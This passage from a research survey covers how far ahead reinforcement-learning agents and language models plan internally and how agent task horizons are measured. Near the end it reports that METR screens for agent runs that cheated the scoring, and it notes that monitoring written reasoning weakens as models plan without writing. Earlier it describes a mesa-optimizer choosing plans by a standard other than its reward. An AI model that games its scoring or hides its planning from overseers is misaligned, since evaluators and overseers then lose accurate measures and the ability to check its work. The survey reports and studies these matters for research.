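The random edits succeeded surprisingly often in some layers, but the edits based on trained probes did better in every case. After a successful edit, arrows elsewhere on the board sometimes changed too, which suggests the agent had formed a new plan around the edit.

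### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the weights of such a network produce a plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one value per square. In 59 of them, high values mark the route of a box or of the agent, usually in one particular direction. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

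The network builds its routes in four stages, which overlap and repeat:

1. It marks squares next to boxes, targets and the agent as the beginnings of possible routes.
2. It extends each route square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and turns mainly when it can't continue straight ahead.
3. It puts negative values on walls and other obstacles. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which allows an alternative to grow.
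4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested the third stage in a level where a route ran into a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network tried to continue the route through the wall instead of abandoning it. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

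The weights that extend a route encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction. Model-free training therefore produced part of a model of the environment, though nobody designed the network to contain one.

This kind of planning has a limited reach. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, however, a route fades after 10 to 15 squares. The 50-step figure is compatible with this shorter distance because 50 steps can include pushing several boxes and walking between them.

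The limit comes partly from signal strength. The original network could solve a zigzag level only on boards up to 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve the level on boards up to 25 × 25. On a 40 × 40 board, multiplying the same weights by 1.4 could make the plan chaotic and trap it in a loop.

### What the agent gains from extra time

In the 2024 study, six extra thinking steps at the start of a level raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, but the benefit shrank slightly with more than 16 steps. The benefit was largest on levels with long solutions. Without the extra time, the agent sometimes pushed the first box onto a target too early and made the level impossible to finish.

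The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle before a move it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Each step carries a small penalty, so a detour increases the total reward only if the better plan gains more than the extra steps lose. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses a similar trade-off in theory. In its formal model, an agent trained without a model of the environment can learn to "think", meaning to change its internal state so that it later chooses a better action.

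Bush and colleagues found that the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training that they could first detect its plans with probes. This supports the view that the agent uses the time to improve its plan.

### Whether the network searches

A network can store a plan without searching for the best one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as producing several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not do this, because they could not find a value for each plan in its activations and the benefit of extra time did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend and revise several routes at once, and compared this to a parallel two-way search.

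The 2025 analysis partly reconciles the two views. It shows that competing routes exist in the network at the same time and that the network selects between them, but it does not appear to compare their total rewards. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, even though its training had penalised every step.

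They describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The experiment with the two routes shows that the network can choose plans by a standard slightly different from the reward it was trained on. Its plans concern only the current puzzle, and none of these experiments tested for goals beyond it.

### How common internal lookahead might be

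Jenner and colleagues chose chess positions where lookahead was likely. They kept only 2.5% of their puzzles, and puzzles are already more tactical than ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. The 92% is therefore a probe's accuracy at predicting a future move in positions of this kind, and doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead. They do not claim that Leela uses lookahead in every position, and simple rules may be enough in most positions.

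The objection is weaker for Sokoban, because Bush and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary levels not selected for difficulty, although they carried out their main interventions in specially built ones. But Sokoban is an unusual task, since careless moves often make a level unsolvable, and the network's board-shaped memory makes routes easy to represent. The evidence from other settings is weaker. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban network without a recurrent memory. In the maze game Mini PacMan, their original probe for the agent's movements detected little, and only a version limited to the next 16 steps gave positive results.

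Chess and Sokoban have fixed rules and show the player the whole board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that have to find food and avoid predators in a world they can only partly see. This suggests that planning may not be confined to puzzles, but it does not establish that these agents use the same mechanism as the chess and Sokoban networks.

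The Sokoban agent is a clear counterexample to the claim that model-free training can produce only reflexes. It also suggests another explanation for Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero could learn Sokoban reasonably well with only two steps of search outside the network. Some of the lookahead may have happened inside the network, where the limit on the depth of the search tree does not apply.

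## How far ahead language models plan internally

The Sokoban agent stores its routes in a board-shaped memory and revises them before it moves. A language model has no such memory and produces its output one token at a time, but it can still prepare later text. Each token it processes leaves activations in every layer, and attention heads at later tokens can use them. Something the model computes at the end of one line of verse can therefore affect the last word of the next line.

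Training gives a language model two reasons to prepare for later tokens. When the model mispredicts a token, training also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens that contributed to the prediction, so it can strengthen a computation that is useless for the next token but helpful ten tokens later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this *pre-caching*. The next token may also depend on a later one. In an example from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the answer to what someone who studies the stars is called is "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", a model needs some information about the noun that follows.

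### What counts as planning

Many claims about planning rest on probes alone. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that simple probes can predict features of a whole response from the activations for the prompt, including its length, the characters in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. They require two things of an internal representation of a later word or concept:

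- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

For example, after "The capital of Texas", a representation of Austin may cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. This is only forward planning, because the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital.

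A successful probe is not enough to show that a model plans ahead, because the features that help the model predict the next token may happen to be informative about later tokens too. This is called the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis. The 2024 study found that breadcrumbs explained most of the lookahead in small models such as GPT-2, while pre-caching became more important in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the hypothesis on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with probes for tokens up to five places ahead. The probes relied more on features that serve the immediate prediction than on pre-cached features.

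The same problem arises over longer distances in stories. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories and divided each into about 12 main events. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes could predict the labels of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each label was. But the next event was the only one for which they beat predictors given just the text so far. For later events, the probes may have picked up only what the story already suggested.

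### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first looked for planning over two tokens. They gave five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All five did well on nouns that take "a". When the noun needed "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the two middle-sized ones did better, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

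To find out how the largest model did this, the researchers used *transcoders*, extra networks that break activations down into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an", and they activated other features that favour "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

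In another task, the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" because the coming number is 1. The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that kind of explanation is less plausible here. The smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Forward planning, which makes the later word available, therefore seems to develop before backward planning, which adapts the earlier word to it.

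### Planning a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen built on a 2025 result from Anthropic about a much longer plan. Researchers there gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the plan affected the words in between as well as the rhyme. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their tools may have missed some.

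The Qwen-3 models planned ahead much less. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. In most couplets, it began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, attention heads retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

The researchers then replaced the features for the original sound with those for a different one. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line, so the altered wording had done little to set up the rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, the model did seem to plan a short phrase,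 such as "in the night".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and the intervention changed Gemma2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

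Maar and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the second line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan, though planning is weaker in smaller models.

The two studies' results differ partly because their tests do. Hanna and Ameisen continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. In Maar and colleagues' test, the wording was the only clue left, so even a small contribution would show. A few words can also be enough to suggest a rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even without the start of the line. The positive result is therefore compatible with plans that cover only the last few words.

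### Where the rhyme is stored

A model could rhyme by storing a plan at the line break, or by looking back at the first line's last word when it needs to. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the two in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, starting with probes. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than guessing from word frequency would, especially in the largest models.

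The researchers then replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they did this in all layers:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line 1 | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

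Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the rhyme information that determines the output moves from the last word to the line break. Replacing all activations at the line break in the most effective single layer switched the rhyme in 63% of cases. Five attention heads account for most of this effect, since changing only the information they carried to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of cases. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

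This also weakens some of the evidence for forward planning. Changing the activations at the last word may only change the sound that the model later looks up, as editing the first line would. A rhyme stored at the line break is better evidence of a plan, and the Anthropic researchers found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The Anthropic result and the Qwen-3 result are therefore compatible. Some models plan the whole line in some poems, while others can rhyme well without such a plan. Size alone doesn't determine which models plan, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and showed no sign of a stored plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from those words. In a couplet example from Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, the descriptions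 indicated that the model planned to end its line with "rabbit", though Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be wrong.

### Plans for paths through a graph

Rhymes require a model to remember one constraint, whereas finding a path requires several dependent steps. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small GPT-style models on three kinds of text: ordinary web pages, sentences from an artificial grammar, and lists of connections between numbered points, each followed by a path from a start to a goal. They studied planning with the grammar and the paths. Instead of probing for particular facts, they compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. This quantity is the mutual information:

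$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The mutual information is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one becomes more predictive of the other.

The researchers measured the mutual information between a code for everything the model had computed before its first output token and codes for its activations at later output tokens. With the artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding, it stayed high. On short paths, it was higher for the second point between start and goal than for the first, which would happen if the model worked backwards from the goal.

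Each path-finding puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. In puzzles the model solved, the researchers measured whether its early computations contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy, a property they call *branch awareness*. On short paths, the mutual information was 7.60 times as high for the unused correct path as for the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. The early computations evidently reflect more than the path the model goes on to write. But the researchers did not alter the activations, so the ratios can't show that the model compares the paths or uses the information.

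In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested lookahead with a puzzle in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole connection before writing any tokens. The researchers trained each model on one branch length and rewarded only the final answer.

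| Model | Steps it could learn to trace internally |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after extra training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, from examples in the prompt | 7 |

A model counts as reaching a given number of steps if it does detectably better than chance. The maximum grows very slowly with model size, but it is not a fixed limit of the architecture. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step ones, even though training directly on eight steps had failed. In earlier research, small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps when trained on a mix of easy and hard puzzles. The main difficulty is apparently discovering a long procedure when only complete success earns credit.

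### When the answer appears during written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called *chain of thought*. A model may have already worked out the answer before it writes these steps, or it may work out the answer as it writes them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* with a probe called Tele-Lens, which uses the activations at a token in the written reasoning to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

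They applied it to Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks by reinforcement learning to make planning as likely as possible to appear.

In the parity task, the model has to decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It counts in writing, one digit at a time. With one digit left, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so a model that looked one digit ahead could have computed the answer a step earlier.

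The cycle task asks whether two points in a network lie on the same loop. Here too, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop, about one step before the reasoning ended.

On general-knowledge questions, the probe found a rough guess within the first few tokens. This guess was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so the early signal did not come from a hidden chain of thought. Skipping the written reasoning when the guess had high confidence spared Qwen3-32B that step on 16% of questions in one commonsense test, with almost no loss of accuracy across all tasks.

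The other predictions also suggest a short horizon. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined for later tokens. The probe predicted the length of the reasoning well only when it could be inferred from the length of the question. Xu, Yu and colleagues call the models' planning horizon "myopic", referring to how far ahead the models plan rather than to their goals.

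### Why the findings differ

Studies disagree largely because they define planning differently. The longest reported planning distances, such as four story events ahead, come from probes. The distances are shorter when researchers also test whether the information a probe finds adds to what the text already reveals, whether the model uses it, and whether it affects the words leading up to the planned content.

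How far ahead a model plans depends just as much on the task. A model can retrieve a rhyme word from memory many tokens before using it, but it may not have the answer to a parity question until the last moment, because it must first count every digit. Hanna and Ameisen argue that models learn planning piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes, starting with those that most improve their predictions. Results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a model plans on another.

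Larger models generally plan more, but the type of training may also matter. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake has no consequences. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest could create more pressure to plan. Results from the 7-billion-parameter model in the Tele-Lens study don't support this, since its answers on the parity and cycle tasks appeared as late as those of Qwen3-32B. However, the smaller model could write down every step, so it had little need to plan them internally.

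### Writing the plan down

A model that can write does not need to hold a long plan in its activations. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can work out one step, write it down and continue from there. A few lines of outline can guide thousands of later tokens. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also trained models to write out the path from the target back to the centre. After only 20 training updates, these models solved puzzles that required 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. The internal limit of five to seven steps applied only when the models had to answer immediately.

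If long plans have to pass through written text, people can monitor them by reading it. This protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, completes half of the tasks that take people about 3 minutes. The task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a plausible range of 167 to 691 days. These figures are based on how long the tasks take people and don't measure how far ahead the models plan.

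Most of the evidence about internal planning comes from models far smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the largest open model in any of these experiments had 70 billion. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models, so they rely on behavioural tests like the one on GPT-5.4. The planning distances measured so far therefore apply to smaller models. Planning increased with scale in several of these studies, which is a reason to expect more of it in larger models.

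## How far ahead language model agents look when they act

A language model agent can act, see what happens and change course, so it makes more sense to count its lookahead depth in actions than in tokens. A single action, such as a command that runs a program's tests, may follow hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

### Where lookahead can enter

Most language model agents run the same loop:

1. The model receives the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
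2. It writes some reasoning about what to do next.
3. It names a tool and the input for it, such as a search query or a line of code.
4. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
5. The loop starts again, until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on actions, tokens or time.

This loop only requires the model to choose its next action, but lookahead can enter in several places. The model can write a plan at the start, which stays in the record and guides later actions. It can reason about the consequences of an action before taking it. The program around the model can run a search that tries several continuations and compares them, much as MuZero does. Training can also give the model habits that help later even if it doesn't work out the consequences at the time, such as saving a copy of a file before editing it.

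### Myopic traps

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents fail at long tasks because reasoning step by step is not planning. Its main tests use a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. The agent starts at an entry named in a question and follows one link at a time to find the answer. The researchers gave it a part of the graph that always contained a correct path, so missing information could not explain a failure.

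Suppose the question is which university a film's director attended. The film's entry links to the director and to the campus where the film was shot. The campus link looks more relevant to a question about universities, but only the director link leads to the answer, one step later.

Wang and colleagues call an action like the first one a *myopic trap*. Its immediate score is among the best, but it leaves the agent much worse off than some alternative would, because the answer is then out of reach or much farther away. They identified these traps from the graph and the scores alone, without running an agent.

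They then compared four ways of choosing a link. The single-step method takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. The simple lookahead method simulates two steps for every available link. The fourth method, FLARE, is the researchers' own and uses a tree search. The table gives averages over three sets of questions:

| What the researchers measured | Single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
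|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still finds the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search falls into more traps than the single-step method, although it considers more paths. It ranks those paths by the same immediate scores, so it drops the useful link in favor of more attractive ones. Performance depended heavily on the first link. When the researchers forced every method to start with a correct link, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed.

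FLARE runs 16 simulations before each decision, each up to three steps long. A language model compares and scores whole simulated paths, and FLARE passes each score back to the action that began the path. The agent takes the best first action, discards the rest of the plan and searches again from its new position.

On the benchmark ComplexWebQuestions, average accuracy across four models and two agent designs was 59.8% with single-step choice, 66.5% with two-step lookahead, and 71.8% with FLARE. In one of the designs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.1% with FLARE, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o without it (58.2%).

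### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

The experiments make a good case for lookahead when immediate scores mislead. They are much weaker evidence that language models cannot plan when they reason, because Wang and colleagues define a reasoning agent as one that picks the action with the highest immediate score:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat r(s, a, s')$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. An agent built this way cannot plan, whatever model supplies the scores. But the definition leaves out lookahead that happens in the model's reasoning. For example, a model that writes "the campus is only where they filmed, so find the director first and then the director's education" has looked two steps ahead.

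The paper's theorems depend on the same assumption. One of them is that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. In the proof, action a has the higher score but leads to no reward, while action b leads one step later to a reward M, which can be arbitrarily large. The proof works because the score contains no information about what comes later. If the score were an accurate Q-function, the greedy agent would choose b. The theorem is therefore about scores that lack this information, and experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's judgement of an action is such a score.

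FLARE is open to the same kind of objection. Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent which searches k steps of an H-step task, and ignores everything after them, can lose at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With a three-step search, a 100-step task and rewards of at most 1, the loss can be 24. Looking three steps ahead delays the problem, and only good estimates of what lies beyond the third step remove it.

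The "long-horizon" tasks in these experiments are also fairly short. Questions in ComplexWebQuestions typically require two to four links, and those in the WebQSP benchmark mainly require one or two. FLARE's gain was 12.0 percentage points on ComplexWebQuestions and 11.7 on WebQSP. If the gain came mostly from looking further ahead, it should have been clearly larger on ComplexWebQuestions. Part of it may therefore come from something simpler, such as comparing whole candidate answers 16 times instead of scoring a single link once.

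The choice of models limits the conclusion further. The diagnosis of traps and early errors used Llama 3.1 8B by default, and the larger comparison added a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. None of the four is a reasoning model, trained to think at length before acting, and all are far behind the best models of late 2026. FLARE could also simulate each link exactly because the graph was known, whereas an agent that sends an email or changes a company's software has to guess what will follow.

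One result in the paper suggests that training could be an alternative to search. The researchers tested agents on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where an agent finds, moves and uses objects, and where some sensible-looking actions make the goal impossible to reach. A standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts reached 77.4% without outside search, a difference from the FLARE result of less than one task.

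### Planning one call at a time or the whole task

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that plan every call in advance and replan only when a call fails. To find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, the second kind of agent would first plan all four calls: look up Google's employee count, find Instagram's parent company, look up that company's employee count, and compare the two.

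The researchers tested both methods on about 3,000 questions over knowledge graphs and Wikipedia, using four newer models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash). Neither method was consistently more accurate.

| Questions | Model | Whole task planned first | One call at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| GrailQA | GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| GrailQA | Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% |
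| Combined HotpotQA | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% |

The first two rows are typical, and the last two show some of the largest differences in each direction. Whole-task planning generally used a third to half as many input tokens, because the model did not have to reread the tool descriptions and the record before every call.

Longer chains of dependent calls lowered accuracy, but mostly by the same amount for both methods. The one-call-at-a-time agent lost significantly more accuracy in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and question type. If choosing one call at a time made agents short-sighted, they should have fallen further behind as the chains got longer.

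An example from the study suggests why. Asked which of two film directors had also been a writer and producer, the one-call-at-a-time agent wrote before its first search that it would gather facts about both and then compare them. It was committed to only one call, but its reasoning already covered the whole task. The number of actions an agent commits to is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it looks. The whole-task agent doesn't necessarily look ahead the way FLARE does, since it writes a single plan without comparing the outcomes of several.

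The one-call-at-a-time agents did show a different kind of short-sightedness by sometimes repeating a call that had just failed. On GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call at least once in 29.3% of questions when it planned call by call, and in 1.9% when it planned the whole task. On the combined HotpotQA questions, the figures were 45.5% and 5.9%. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a complete new plan leads the model to reconsider its approach. The other models repeated calls less often, except for GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA.

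These were well-defined questions with short solutions and fairly reliable tools. Otani and colleagues expect planning one call at a time to remain useful when an agent has to explore to learn what the task involves.

### One reward for a whole episode

How an agent learns the habits that substitute for search depends on how training assigns credit. Most language models are trained with one undiscounted reward at the end of the episode. For an agent, an episode is one complete run from the instruction to the final answer, including all the reasoning and tool calls.

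A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives a total reward R_i. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In the basic version with one final reward, every token the model wrote in attempt i receives the same advantage, A_i. Training makes those tokens more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

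Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts to fix a bug succeed, and that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. If a successful attempt began with a pointless search through the wrong folder, the tokens for that search also get 1.7. Training can separate the useful steps from the pointless ones only over many attempts, because pointless searches also occur in failed attempts.

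The training horizon is therefore the entire episode. The first action gets as much credit as the last, even if thousands of tokens separate them, and no chain of value estimates is needed to pass the reward backwards. This avoids the accumulating errors that Park and colleagues found with bootstrapping, but the learning signal is noisy. If a good first action raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 attempts with each option before the difference reaches two standard errors. If all attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as in the combination lock. Pretraining helps because the model can already solve some tasks when reinforcement learning begins.

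Discounting would change this picture a great deal, depending on whether a step is a token or a tool call. A reward 20,000 tokens away would shrink to two billionths of its value with γ = 0.999 per token, while a reward 50 tool calls away would keep 61% with γ = 0.99 per call. Since the only reward comes at the end, the per-call discount would mainly favour shorter solutions, as a success after 20 calls would keep 82% of its value.

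However long an episode is, the reward doesn't directly reflect what happens after it ends. If only the tests count, an agent gets full reward for code that passes them but that nobody can maintain, because the maintenance problems come later. A grader who marks down such code can bring some of those later problems into the reward, in the way Farquhar and colleagues' overseer does. Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

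### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known numbers on long tasks come from METR's task-completion time horizon. Its calculation starts with people. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, has them attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A logistic curve relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

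$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

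| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for long tasks are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks behind that estimate, which METR (2026) released in January, take people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. Its reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and in June METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat those runs.

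The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates.

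Two reanalyses help show which of these findings are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

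### Why a week-long task need not take week-long foresight

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, which rules out the most obvious way to finish long tasks without foresight. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

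Such a task requires memory and persistence, but an agent can still do it one piece at a time. It runs the program, reads the error message, fixes the error and runs the program again. It doesn't have to foresee later problems, because each one will show up after the previous one is fixed.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. An agent can complete longer tasks by correcting more of its mistakes, without looking further ahead. Suppose a task takes 100 actions and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that errs on 1% of its actions and corrects none of its mistakes finishes the task 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time. It would then have a 37% chance of finishing a task of 1,000 actions,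 a tenfold increase in its time horizon.

Agents can't reliably correct mistakes that they don't notice or can't undo, which is why the knowledge-graph traps are so damaging. Single-step agents recovered from only about one in twenty errors there. In software, a badly chosen data format might pass every test for days and then prove impossible to change. Tasks with many decisions like this would test foresight better than long tasks in general, and METR's time horizon does not distinguish between the two.

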